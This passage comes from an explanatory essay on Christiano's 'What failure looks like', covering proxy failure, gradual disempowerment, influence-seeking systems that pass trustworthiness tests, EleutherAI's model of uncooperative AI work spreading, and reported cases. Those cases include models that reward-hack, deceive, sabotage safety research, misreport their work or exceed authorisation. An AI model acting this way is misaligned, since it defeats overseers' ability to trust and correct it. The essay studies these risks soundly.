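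Clarke, who takes these figures from a podcast, thinks the pressure may have left cities less safe than they would have been without CompStat. This is hard to judge because police departments introduced other measures at the same time, and even a 40% fall is large. The case is clearer evidence that a proxy can exaggerate progress than that pursuing it made things worse.

Legislators may optimise laws to look as if they address real problems and help constituents. Christiano expects that they will eventually do this by undermining people's ability to perceive problems at all and telling them increasingly convincing stories about where the world is going.

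The four cases are worse together because each institution helps to correct the others. A customer with a bad mattress can complain to a regulator. If the mattress industry has captured the regulator, legislators can replace its head, and if they don't, voters can replace the legislators. But voters have to know that something is wrong, and they learn this partly from crime figures, company reports and politicians. If only one proxy fails, the rest of this chain still works, but if all of them fail, every institution that might repair one proxy is relying on another bad one.

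The later stages of these stories are much more speculative than the early ones. To hide its failures, a police system would have to get around victim surveys, journalists and officers who talk. Clarke notes that people caught the manipulation of CompStat partly because human institutions are fairly easy to understand, and worries that machine learning systems are not. Rohin Shah replied that researchers can inspect an artificial network more easily than a brain, so replacing officers one by one needn't make a force harder to understand. He conceded that replacing the whole force with a single system probably would.

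### Why there might be no agreed moment of failure

Christiano doesn't expect a day when everyone can see that things have gone wrong. Over short periods, the forces taking control away from people would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Well-informed people would argue about whether the aims AI systems were in effect pursuing were much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials, and he thinks both sides would have legitimate arguments. Much of the public would sense that something was wrong and might support populist reformers, but he expects most of the reforms to be badly directed.

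The optimists would also have better evidence. They could point to rising incomes, falling crime and high life satisfaction, because the systems would be working to improve these figures. Clarke points out that people who thought something was going wrong might have only a vague sense that the world isn't as good as it could be. Christiano described an extreme case in the discussion of *What failure looks like*, in which engineers train AI systems to do only things that would look acceptable to people on video. He thinks this would probably stop the systems from killing anyone, and that the videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong. By then, people would have to understand facts that were too complicated for them in order to see the problem.

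A healthy society would also have good figures, some uneasy citizens and experts who disagreed, so disagreement about whether society is in trouble is no evidence for Christiano's story. The story will be hard to test unless somebody finds a measure that nobody has been optimising. For crime, this might be a survey of victims by an outside organisation that has no influence over police pay.

### What happens to a state that slows down

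Some governments might limit the use of AI anyway. Christiano expects them to fall behind quickly, economically and militarily. Suppose two countries start out equal, and the cautious one grows by 3% a year while the other grows by 6%. After 20 years the faster country is nearly 1.8 times as rich, so it can outspend the cautious one on armed forces by the same ratio without taxing people more heavily. The cautious country also looks like a failure to its own voters, because the systems elsewhere are optimising, among other things, for looking prosperous.

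This is in some tension with the rest of the story, because the more a country's growth consists of manipulation and false reports, the less it helps in a war. A factory that exists only on paper produces no drones. For both to hold, AI has to make the faster country really stronger while serving its people less and less. This is possible, since wars and export markets test a country's strength and not whether its citizens live well. But falling behind needn't mean losing control, since plenty of countries keep their own laws despite having a much bigger neighbour. Countries might also agree to slow down together, and Christiano says little about why they would fail to.

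### How likely, and for how long

Part I describes what might happen if people fail at *intent alignment*, which means getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want. It is not a forecast that they will. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Christiano said his median outcome was that people solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they don't, he thinks they will most likely still solve enough of it to avoid blatant failures, such as systems tampering with sensors or killing people, for a long time. Part I is therefore closer to a case where people narrowly fail at intent alignment than to the worst case.

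He also said that Part I might not last long, because he expects AI to accelerate growth enormously. If someone has surrounded the sun with solar collectors by 2050, he said, it isn't clear that anyone will really care what happened in 2048 and 2049. He guessed that perhaps a year might pass between things going seriously wrong and machines openly taking over. He focused on this period because he thinks it would be people's last chance to act. His view on this was closer to Carl Shulman's than it first seemed, since Shulman doubted that a long, slow decline would be stable.

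Society's ability to correct these failures depends heavily on how long Part I takes. Over 30 years, a school system has time to discover that a curriculum doesn't work and to try two more, but in one year it would learn almost nothing. Clarke suspects that faster change would be worse overall, because institutions move slowly even when people are alarmed. Clarke also sees some benefit in speed, since climate change might have prompted more action if its effects had appeared faster.

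### Whether people could turn back

A society that had drifted for a while could still recover, so the outcome is catastrophic only if something makes the loss permanent or nearly so. Christiano's post is vague about this. Clarke tried to fill the gap with five mechanisms, and looked for historical cases of each:

| What gets in the way | How it might work with AI | Historical case |
|---|---|---|
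| Anyone who acts alone loses | A police chief who drops a cheap predictive system reports more crime | Power companies that gave up fossil fuels would have lost business |
| People who profit resist regulation | A chief executive lobbies against limits on AI | Five oil companies spent €251 million on lobbying the EU from 2010 |
| It isn't clear that anything is wrong | All the official figures are good | Trade with the British made Māori tribes richer at first |
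| People become dependent and lose skills | Medical schools close because AI does the work of doctors | Farming communities grew too large to live by foraging again |
| The system fights back | AI systems work to divide the reform movement | The British in New Zealand confiscated land and went to war |

The first three mainly cause delay, and the loss becomes permanent only with the last two. To show how strong dependence can be, Clarke imagines research proving that electricity will make the future worse. People would try to modify the grid, and some would attack the research, but hardly anyone would give up electricity. How hard the systems would resist depends on what they can do. A narrow police system optimising for fewer complaints by the end of the day might better protect people who don't complain. A more general one might get a government to cut funding for research into its replacement.

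Of the historical cases, New Zealand is the closest to Christiano's Part I. In 1769 the Māori were its only inhabitants. Tribes sold land for guns and tools, and each had good reason to, because those without guns suffered terribly in the wars between tribes. In 1848 alone, the British bought more than 30% of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money, and by 1872 they had a great deal of control over its future. Trading benefited each tribe but left the Māori as a whole worse off. However, the British had their own aims from the start, so they resemble the influence-seeking systems of Part II more than a badly chosen proxy.

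Farming shows that a technology can become permanent even if its harms do not. It arguably made life worse for thousands of years, through epidemics, harder work and a poorer diet, and nobody could go back. Yet many of the farmers' descendants live longer and more comfortably than any forager did. Clarke also looked only for cases that ended badly, and suggests that somebody should look for ones that ended well. For example, in 1987 governments agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although companies made money from them and most people could not see the damage.

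It is also unclear how bad the final state would be. Clarke describes four versions, which range from people slowly dying out, as insects do when a more powerful species takes over their habitat, to people living fairly worthwhile lives in a world they had steered well enough to keep much of what they value. The version that Clarke thinks Christiano had in mind is better than today's world, so someone comparing the two might not call it a failure, but people control only a small part of what they could have had.

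### Vinegar, current events and the cost of cheating

The forum post *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* objects that people have had powerful new optimisers before. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, which finds the best solution to problems where both the objective and the limits are simple sums. He later used it to plan his diet, and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer recommended. When it recommended 500 gallons of vinegar, Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and followed a common-sense diet.

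The story supports the premise that proxies fail under strong optimisation, and it includes the ad hoc restrictions that Christiano predicts. It counts against the claim that people will be unable to stop. But Dantzig had several advantages that a society might not have. He could see at once that the answer was absurd. He would not have noticed the problem with a diet that looked sensible but damaged his kidneys over 30 years. He also still knew how to eat normally, and he had no competitors who could put him out of business by following the diet he rejected.

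The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, by contrast, asked whether *What failure looks like* described a future catastrophe or was "just a description of current events". He thought civilisation had already lost most of its ability to get anything it can't measure quickly, and that existing algorithms were making this worse.

The failures at Amazon, at OpenAI and in the hospital software fit the early premises quite well. But people noticed all three and found remedies, so they can still replace a bad proxy when they have a reason to. If Mowshowitz is right that the decline began long before machine learning, the mechanism is more believable, but the case that AI will make it catastrophic is weaker, since societies have so far lived with it.

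Economists have studied a related problem for decades. A *principal*, such as a shop owner, hires an *agent*, such as an assistant, who knows more about what happens in the shop and may have different aims. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that Christiano's fears don't fit what this research has found about how agents fail their principals.

A standard result is that a principal can often pay an agent enough to keep them honest. Suppose a shop assistant could steal $40 a day, and the owner would notice half the time. The owner offers a bonus at closing time, which the assistant loses if caught. An honest assistant gets the whole bonus, while a thief gets $40 and, on average, half the bonus, so honesty pays if the bonus is at least $80. Economists call the extra amount the agent gets an *agency rent*. It is a limited cost to the owner, and the shop stays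 in business.

Now suppose the owner notices only one theft in ten. The bonus then has to be $400, and at one in a hundred it has to be $4,000. At some point the owner is better off not hiring anyone. Hanson's reassurance therefore depends on principals being able to detect cheating or do without the agent. Christiano doubts they could do either. Economists' models also rarely include agents who are more intelligent than their principals, so the research doesn't show what would happen in Christiano's scenario.

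Besides, much of Part I isn't about cheating in this sense. The mattress company's advertising system does exactly what the company pays it to do, and this leaves the customers worse off. Hanson's objection applies more to the passages he quotes from Christiano, which are about influence-seeking systems and automated companies that take the money and run.

### When institutions no longer need people

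Christiano's story begins with a failure to align AI systems. Clarke worried in a footnote that something similar could happen even if people solved alignment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a detailed argument of this kind. Jan Kulveit, its lead author, had earlier offered reasons for careful optimism about Christiano's post.

"Gradual Disempowerment" gives two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well. People influence institutions explicitly, for instance by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human work and thought, which gives them a reason to keep people alive, skilled and reasonably willing. You can buy a cup of coffee because many farmers, shippers and baristas benefit from helping to produce it, and because you have money, which most people get because they can do useful work. In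 the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed around 60% for more than a century.

If AI can do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people, wages shrink and money stops flowing mainly to people. Governments would also depend less on people's wages. If taxes on wages bring in 70% of a state's revenue, a general strike would be a serious threat, and neglecting schools would eventually cost the state money. If that share falls to 5% because most taxes come from AI companies, the state could still treat its citizens well, but it would have much less need to.

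Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change, because firms that keep people closely involved would lose to firms that don't. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a person needs years of training, and employers pay taxes and follow safety rules for workers that don't apply to software. Students would also stop learning skills they expected machines to take over, which would give employers even more reason to automate. Each institution's change puts pressure on the others, because companies that grow rich from AI can spend the money on politics and shaping public opinion.

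In the milder version of the outcome, people live comfortably on dividends or a state income while their share of economic power shrinks towards nothing. In the harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people can't afford basic necessities even though the economy is booming by official measures.

Two imaginary towns show how this differs from Part I. The first undergoes gradual disempowerment without any proxy failure. A factory owner there replaces 10,000 workers with AI systems that do precisely what she wants. Nobody has deceived her, and she can correct the systems whenever she likes. But the workers have lost their wages and the power to strike, and the town council, which now depends on the owner's taxes, has less reason to listen to them.

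In the second town everyone has kept their job. But an automated tutor teaches children to pass reading tests, the police system discourages complaints, and advisers send investors favourable reports about projects that do nothing. The town needs its people as much as ever, and they could bring it to a halt by refusing to work, but they don't because all the figures look good. This example shows the failure in Part I without the loss of power that comes from losing work.

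Better measures, or AI systems that really tried to do what their operators wanted, would help the second town but not the workers in the first. Giving those workers shares in the factory would help them, but Christiano's investors already have shares and lack reliable information. One claim by Kulveit and colleagues involves both mechanisms. They argue that institutions already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and that AI systems will pursue those rewards more effectively. Goodhart's law makes disempowerment worse in this case, but most of their argument doesn't depend on it.

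It is hard to establish how much institutions serve people because they depend on those people. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that we have never seen this dependence disappear. Pensioners offer a partial test. Most do no paid work, yet in many democracies they have a lot of political influence, so votes and property can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners live in countries that depend on workers, and most of those workers have parents and expect to retire. A country in which hardly anybody worked might treat its citizens differently.

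### Would people put up with it?

In both stories, people lose control of institutions they once ran, and one might expect them to resist. The philosopher Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios on these grounds in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He examines the account by Kulveit and colleagues and another by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many lesser harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He argues that both accounts include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline.

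Jedlička has in mind a pattern familiar from history, in which people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and act. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–12, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike for rules on the use of AI. He thinks similar movements may grow, partly because AI threatens skilled professionals who know how to organise, though people who depend on the AI industry for their living may form a bloc to defend it. He also thinks a uniform worldwide slide towards loss of control is unlikely because countries will differ. The European Union regulates markets and protects workers more than the United States does, and China's government tightly controls its economy and public debate.

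He adds that the reaction could come before the technology. If enough people believe that extremely powerful AI is close, their response might change how companies develop it, or stop them from developing it. He calls a large upheaval of this kind a *social singularity*.

The critique addresses Kulveit and colleagues and doesn't discuss Christiano, whose story already includes populist movements and governments that slow down. Applied to Part I, it counts against the sixth premise, that people can't reverse course, and part of the third, since people who object may refuse to hand over decisions in the first place. It doesn't affect the claims that trial and error favours measurable goals, that machine learning widens the gap and that proxies fail under pressure. People might also revolt against the wrong thing, as Christiano expects, and Jedlička gives little reason to think an angry public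 would choose better proxies.

This objection weakens the gradual disempowerment argument's claims that AI will replace people everywhere and that pressures on different institutions mostly reinforce each other. It doesn't weaken the central claim that institutions will serve people less well if they stop needing people. People's ability to resist also often depends on being needed. The screenwriters could strike because studios wanted scripts, while the machine-breakers, as Jedlička acknowledges, had little lasting direct effect.

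Resistance would therefore have the best chance while employers and governments still relied on people, which is when the reaction in advance that he describes would happen. But he also accepts that the gradual path could continue for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted it, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order for decades.

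## Why selection for measured performance might favour systems that seek influence

A society that had drifted from its own purposes might still recover, unless something in it worked to stop people from changing course. Christiano later said he thinks the failures in Part I of *What failure looks like* would become permanent mainly through misaligned power-seeking, in which AI systems gain power in pursuit of aims nobody intended them to have. Part II of the post explains how engineers might produce such systems unintentionally, just by repeatedly selecting whatever scored well.

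Christiano calls these systems influence-seeking, and he counts control of the military as a central example of influence. A system could also gain influence by earning money, running on more computers or shaping the next version of itself. Vox, a news site, took the term to mean influence over people, with the danger coming from extremely persuasive machines. Carl Shulman pointed out the mistake, and Christiano agreed that his wording probably gave people the wrong idea.

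Shulman also wanted readers to understand that, in the end state, any army that mattered would consist of robots, so AI systems that controlled the robots could overpower everyone else. Christiano accepted that people had misunderstood this. But he expects failure to come before machines could defeat a united humanity, because they have easier ways to take control than winning a clean war.

### Two tutors with the same score

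In machine learning, a *policy* is whatever determines what a system does in each situation. Training in effect searches through an enormous number of policies for ones that score well.

Suppose there are two versions of the city's reading tutor. One chooses exercises it predicts will help children read. The other chooses whatever it predicts will get it installed in more schools, and it correctly predicts that the city renews contracts for tutors with high test scores. Both prepare the children well for the test and score 85. The training procedure selects only on the score, so it is as likely to keep the second tutor as the first.

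One reader, Erich Grunewald, thought this sounded circular. He asked why it should matter whether a behaviour also brings influence, if training rewards whatever raises the score. Christiano answered with a competent policy that aims to produce paperclips in the very long run. Such a policy could work out that it needs a good score now to make paperclips later, and training would then select it for that score. Training would leave the interest in paperclips, or in influence, in place without rewarding it, because it leads to the same behaviour as the intended aim for as long as training lasts.

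In ordinary reward hacking, by contrast, a system gets its score by doing something its designers would object to if they saw it. John Maxwell, another commenter, cited a well-known case in which an AI system in a boat-racing game collected power-ups instead of finishing the race. He asked why the system didn't finish the race to fool its designers, if doing what they want is such a good way to gain influence.

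Christiano replied that he was mostly worried about influence-seeking that arises inside a system partly by chance and then survives selection, rather than about systems that receive a goal and discover that influence helps them achieve it. The boat is a poor test of this because a policy that only steers a boat cannot predict how its designers will react. Part II is about policies that understand the world well enough to make that prediction.

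Christiano expects influence-seeking systems to begin by being useful and looking harmless. They might make money for their owners, or give sensible policy advice so that more people consult them. Occasionally one might fail badly, for example if an automated police system started seizing resources to avoid being shut down. He says that even then, cases where a proxy has broken down completely can't be sharply separated from cases where the system was never pursuing the proxy.

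The argument applies whenever people try many things that can reason about the world and keep the ones that perform well, regardless of the details of training. This includes engineers adjusting an automated company until its profits rise. Christiano's other examples are organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth.

### How often training would produce one

Christiano is worried because a wide variety of goals lead to influence-seeking. A system that aims to make paperclips would benefit from more resources, as would one that aims to raise a share price or prove theorems. Far fewer goals match what the designers intended, so if training picked a capable policy at random, that policy would probably have some other goal.

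But his reason for reassurance is that training modifies successful policies a little at a time instead of picking them at random. An early version of the tutor can't predict how a city council awards contracts, so an aim such as getting into more schools wouldn't raise its score. If it is already roughly trying to teach children to read by the time it can make such predictions, further training may just make it better at teaching them.

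Christiano then qualifies this reassurance. Suppose the tutor has become sophisticated but still has an imperfect idea of what the city wants, and it loses points because it handles poetry badly. Training could correct this by improving the tutor's idea of good reading, or by strengthening its tendency to work out what the city will reward and do that. Either change would raise the score, and Christiano sees no reason to expect the first rather than the second.

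The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. If the right aim is firmly in place before a system can benefit from a different one, gradual training is a real protection. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers, but he finds it "very plausible" that they would appear by default. He also thinks it possible, though less likely, that they would appear almost every time even if engineers made a concerted effort to prevent it. He doesn't offer a calculation to support these judgements.

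Modern language models learn from a vast amount of human writing before reinforcement learning begins, so they start with a decent idea of what people mean by helping a child to read. This makes the intended aim easier to find. But the same writing covers contracts, exams and how people get promoted, so there may be no long early period in which a model is too simple to benefit from influence-seeking.

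Jan Kulveit suggested another reason for optimism, which is that influence-seeking may require more computation. The second tutor has to choose good exercises and also work out how they serve its other aim. If engineers reward systems for using less computation, the first tutor will score slightly higher. But a system that had learned once that good scores lead to more contracts might not need to work this out again for every exercise, and the extra computation could then be too small to matter.

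### When looking trustworthy becomes the target

Testing systems for good behaviour as well as performance may not solve this problem. Christiano argues that if people give more influence to systems that seem nice and straightforward, then seeming that way becomes the best strategy for gaining influence. Here the goal (G) is a trustworthy system, and the proxy (M) is passing the test.

Suppose engineers have 1,000 candidate systems, of which 100 are influence-seeking. Their test passes 95% of the straightforward systems and half of the influence-seeking ones, leaving 855 and 50 respectively. The test is imperfect but worth having, because it reduces the influence-seeking share from 10% to 5.5%.

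Now suppose the influence-seeking systems can predict what the test rewards, and all of them pass. Their share of the remaining systems rises to 10.5%, because the test rejects only honest systems that made a mistake. The engineers are also likely to trust the remaining systems more and give them more to do. A careless test could therefore make things worse, as Christiano warns. The numbers are invented to illustrate that a test's value depends on how the two kinds of system behave when they take it. Engineers can't measure that without already knowing which systems are which.

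Christiano calls efforts to suppress influence-seeking "immune systems", and he thinks they work only while the people or machines running them have some advantage in knowledge or reasoning. An auditor can catch a corrupt official because the auditor understands accounts about as well as the official does. If AI systems become more sophisticated than people, machines will have to do most of the auditing, and their training could make them seek influence too.

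Tobias Baumann pointed out that people, companies and other organisations already seek influence, and that societies can usually keep this in check to some degree. Engineers can also test an AI system in ways that no auditor can test an official. They can run the same system thousands of times, change one detail of its situation to see whether its behaviour changes, and examine its internal activity. Engineers don't need to be cleverer than the system to do this, so society's checks needn't fail as soon as AI reasons better than people, although engineers still have to interpret what they find.

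Christiano suggests that influence-seeking would be less likely if engineers avoided *end-to-end optimisation*, which means training an entire system on only the final result. The city could build its tutor from two parts, one that estimates each child's reading level and one that picks exercises for that level, and check each separately. People would then better understand what kind of reasoning had developed in each part. But the tutor might teach less well than one trained end to end, and a competitor might sell an end-to-end tutor.

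He expects many people to understand the general danger but to find it hard to say how large it is. Since the precautions could be expensive, governments and companies may wait for a clear warning. If they deal well with small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one.

### How a small share could grow

So far the argument shows only why training might fail to remove influence-seeking systems. If they score exactly as well as other systems, selection by score doesn't change their share. For their share to grow, they need some advantage, which would most plausibly come after training. A system that tries to get more users, more computing power or more influence over how people build its successors will sometimes succeed.

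As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose 1% of the AI systems in use seek influence, so the ratio of these systems to others is 1 to 99. If they grow by 10% more than the rest in each round of replacement and expansion, each round multiplies that ratio by 1.1.

| Round | Influence-seeking share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 2.6% |
| 24 | 9% |
| 48 | About half |
| 72 | 91% |

Hardly anyone would notice the share growing in the first ten rounds. It takes 24 rounds to reach 9%, and then only 24 more to reach half.

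Suppose people find and remove a fraction r of the influence-seeking systems each round. The ratio is then multiplied by 1.1 × (1 − r), which is less than 1 if r is above 1/11, or about 9.1%. Removing 8% a round only slows the growth, while removing 10% reverses it. People can therefore keep the ratio falling without catching every influence-seeking system, as long as they keep removing them slightly faster than they spread.

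The example assumes that both rates stay the same. If people miss the systems that are hardest to detect, the removal rate will fall over time, and the share could shrink for years before it starts to grow. Nobody has measured a growth advantage of 10%, or of any other size, for influence-seeking AI.

### EleutherAI's two pools

In 2026 the research group EleutherAI published a more detailed model of this contest. It divides the work that AI systems do in building the next generation of AI systems into two pools. Cooperative work supports human oversight and tends to make later systems support it too, while uncooperative work is misbehaviour that tends to make later systems misbehave. The pools consist of tasks, so a single AI system that misbehaves on 5% of its tasks contributes to both.

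Four processes change the balance between the pools:

- Each pool reproduces itself, because new systems inherit a lot from the methods and data behind the old ones.
- Some cooperative work leaks into the uncooperative pool by accident, for instance when well-meant training has an effect that nobody foresaw. Nothing leaks the other way.
- People and cooperative AI systems detect some of the uncooperative work. This gets harder as AI systems become more complex, and because some uncooperative work goes into avoiding detection.
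- They repair some of what they detect, either by throwing the work away or by correcting the system so that it does cooperative work instead.

In EleutherAI's central estimate, both pools reproduce equally well, unlike in the example with the 10% advantage. The researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that uncooperative systems would probably spread better, but EleutherAI treats this as an open question. The model also measures time by growth in AI labour rather than by the calendar, so faster AI progress makes everything happen sooner without changing the final balance.

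To choose a starting point, EleutherAI looked at how often AI companies catch their models misbehaving. OpenAI's monitoring found deception at rates between 1.6% and 4.8%, depending on the model. Google DeepMind found sabotage in about 2–3% of simulated coding and research tasks, but in well under 1% when it made the scenarios more natural. EleutherAI settled on 2.5% and assumed that monitoring catches half of all misbehaviour, which makes the true rate 5%. The evidence for that assumption is weak, and EleutherAI considers anything from 30% to 90% plausible for the share caught.

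With these central estimates, the uncooperative share rises from 5% and levels off at about 25%. EleutherAI regards anything above 10% as high risk, though it admits that the line is somewhat arbitrary. To see why the share stops at 25%, follow 100 units of work through the model's equations at that point (rounded to whole units):

| | Cooperative | Uncooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Each pool reproduces itself | 75 | 25 |
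| About 6% of cooperative work leaks | 70 | 30 |
| People and machines repair about a fifth of the uncooperative work | 72 | 24 |

Repair removes 6 units from the uncooperative pool. Four disappear, for example because a filter blocks the output, and two become cooperative. That leaves 24 uncooperative units out of 96, which is 25% again. Leakage alone would raise the share to only about 5%, so most of the increase comes from uncooperative work producing more uncooperative work.

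The share changes gradually and, on the central path, passes 10% when AI systems contribute about ten times as much as people to AI development. If recent growth continued, this would be about 1.4 years after the two contributions became equal. The model shows no abrupt change when they are equal, or when people hand over most of the work. This resembles Christiano's expectation that there might be no agreed moment at which things went wrong, but it is partly because EleutherAI built the model to keep rates such as leakage constant.

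### What would keep the share below 10%

EleutherAI changed one estimate at a time to see what would bring the long-run share under its line:

| What changes | How much it has to change |
|---|---|
| Leakage from cooperative work | Falls by about half |
| Uncooperative work's ability to reproduce itself | Falls about 30% below that of cooperative work |
| Monitoring | Becomes about 3 times as effective |
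| Speed of repair | Becomes about 6 times as fast |

EleutherAI treats the first two mainly as facts about the world that may turn out better or worse than it estimated. The other two are easier to influence. Making monitoring three times as effective has the same effect in the model whether it happens because the problem is easier than expected or because companies spend three times as much on it. Even extremely fast repair leaves the share at about 8%, because people can't repair what they haven't detected.

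If human developers became more careful today, or the uncooperative share started lower, the model's long-run outcome would not change, because human work becomes a tiny part of the total. This may be too pessimistic about human care, since the model counts leakage from later AI work separately, and better methods developed now could reduce that leakage too.

Because the estimates are uncertain, EleutherAI also ran the model many times with values drawn from plausible ranges. The share stayed below 10% in 35% of the runs. The runs became somewhat more dangerous when leakage and reproduction varied over time, because a temporary surge in uncooperative work can do lasting damage, but the safety gained during a lull doesn't last. With large variations, the share stayed below 10% in only 20–27% of runs.

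People inside such a world would see only the misbehaviour they detected. If the detected rate was no higher than today's when AI and human contributions became equal, the chance of staying below the line rose from 35% to 60%. If it was higher, the chance fell to 29%. The detected rate is therefore useful, but a low rate doesn't guarantee a good outcome. For every run that went well, another went badly even though its detected misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good run's.

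EleutherAI's most important caveat is that it treats all misbehaviour as self-propagating, which isn't true today. For example, an AI model that falsely claims to have run a test won't make the next model more dishonest unless the false claim somehow affects that model's training. EleutherAI expects misbehaviour to spread more effectively over time, and describes its own way of including this as crude. If only a tenth of misbehaviour spreads, the uncooperative share ends up at around 1.5% instead of 25%.

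This assumption matters more than any of the changes in the table, so the 25% shows what would follow if misbehaviour as common as today's could reproduce itself, and is not a forecast. The model could be too optimistic, because leakage might rise as AI systems take on more ambitious tasks. It could also be too pessimistic, because its safety spending never responds to rising misbehaviour, whereas a real company would probably spend more. The model also becomes less reliable above 10%, because a large uncooperative pool might do more than avoid detection.

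One of the model's predictions is that newer audits will find more misbehaviour in an AI model that hasn't changed, and in Anthropic's published results they generally do. But improvements in auditing methods alone would produce the same result, so it is only weak evidence that misbehaviour can spread.

### What companies have found in trained models

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, reports the experiment most relevant to Part II. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded, including deception, cooperation with malicious requests and sabotage of safety research.

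Standard safety training only partly solved the problem. The model behaved well in ordinary conversations but still misbehaved on some longer tasks it carried out as an agent. Christiano worries about this kind of gap, where a system does well on whatever resembles the test. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting was simpler and worked much better. The model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour didn't develop.

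The study shows that selecting for a score can give a model broad bad tendencies that nobody asked for. However, the researchers had supplied the information about cheating and chosen tasks that allowed it. The model also got its score by cheating, so better tasks would have prevented the problem, whereas the influence-seeking policy Christiano describes in Part II gets its score by doing the task properly, and better tasks would not expose it.

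In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond what users had authorised without asking first.

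The model had also become better at completing complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. OpenAI had been trying to reduce "model laziness", its term for stopping before a task is finished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep a model within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. If the score rewards finished tasks and only sometimes penalises overstepping, training will favour models that treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. This could explain the problem, but OpenAI had not yet established the cause and published no figures with the announcement.

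Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI plans to investigate and then use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. It will keep the same underlying model for later versions of GPT-6. This is an attempt to repair the proxy, and it could well work. The new training will reward whatever OpenAI's graders recognise as honest reporting and staying within scope, so its success depends on how much the graders can observe.

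The case is evidence for both sides. A more capable model got worse in ways that matter for oversight, as pessimists would predict. But testing revealed this, and OpenAI gave up a planned release, which corresponds to removing a system from the population in the selection example.

Anthropic's experience in the same month suggests that models don't have to overstep more as they become more capable. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model got the best results so far on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. The model was much less likely than other recent ones to act outside the limits it had been given or to do things that are hard to reverse. Anthropic had widened its tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, and outside evaluators including METR tested the model before release.

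Even so, Anthropic did not return to its earlier, more confident view of the danger. In July, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rated the alignment risk of Claude Fable 5, then the company's most capable public model, as "very low". In August, its *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low". Anthropic explained on 1 September, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, that recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Three weeks later, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low".

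The rating is a judgement, not a measured probability. In the August report, Anthropic bases it on several separate claims. It considers its models unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and very unlikely to have a severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. It is more concerned about misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, though it expects little harm from that either. It mentions two limitations, among others: models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes, and their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they get larger.

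These limitations are close to Christiano's worry about tests. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a record score on the audit could come from better behaviour or from better recognition of tests. Basing scenarios on real incidents should help, because such scenarios are probably harder to tell apart from real work. Anthropic also has an interest in rating its own models favourably, although it changed the rating to a less favourable one shortly before releasing a model.

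### Misbehaving on a task and seeking lasting influence

A model that cheats on a test and a model that seeks influence may do the same thing on a given day, such as using access that nobody gave them. Cheating serves the current task, so it should stop when the task ends and become rarer when honest work is the easier way to succeed. Influence-seeking would continue from one task to the next. The model would acquire access, resources or copies of itself that were no use for the current task, and might accept a worse result now in return for more control later. It might also try to give its successors the same aim.

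Companies have observed the first kind of misbehaviour many times, in tests and in attacks on real organisations. There is no public evidence of the second kind in a deployed AI system. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are the hardest case to classify, because hundreds of them worked together, but they seem to have been trying to get a passing score. GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped its limits while trying to finish tasks people had given it.

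Anthropic's 2025 experiment comes closer, because a model that sabotages safety research could make later models harder to oversee, which is part of what EleutherAI means by uncooperative work. But researchers designed the experiment to study this problem, and sabotage in one session doesn't show that a model has a stable aim it would pursue for months. EleutherAI also says that current misbehaviour is mostly ineffective at spreading, and that the part that might spread was so small in Google DeepMind's audits that it was hard to measure.

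This lack of evidence is informative, even though a capable influence-seeking system would behave well whenever anyone was looking. Training changes systems gradually, so clumsy influence-seekers should normally appear before skilful ones, and people should catch some of them. They have caught a lot of clumsy cheating but very little that looks like a lasting attempt to gain power. This is moderately good evidence that such aims are rare in current models. It is weaker evidence about future models, which engineers will train on tasks that last for months, where doing the job well often involves keeping money, access and allies from one week to the next.

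## When many automated systems fail together

Christiano's route ends in what he calls a *correlated automation failure*, from which society could not recover. "Correlated" means that when one system fails, others become more likely to fail too.

### From a local shock to no way back

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano expects the failure to start during a crisis, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. He argues that a crisis would provide the first shock, and that a society barely able to recover in a normal year would first lose that ability during a crisis.

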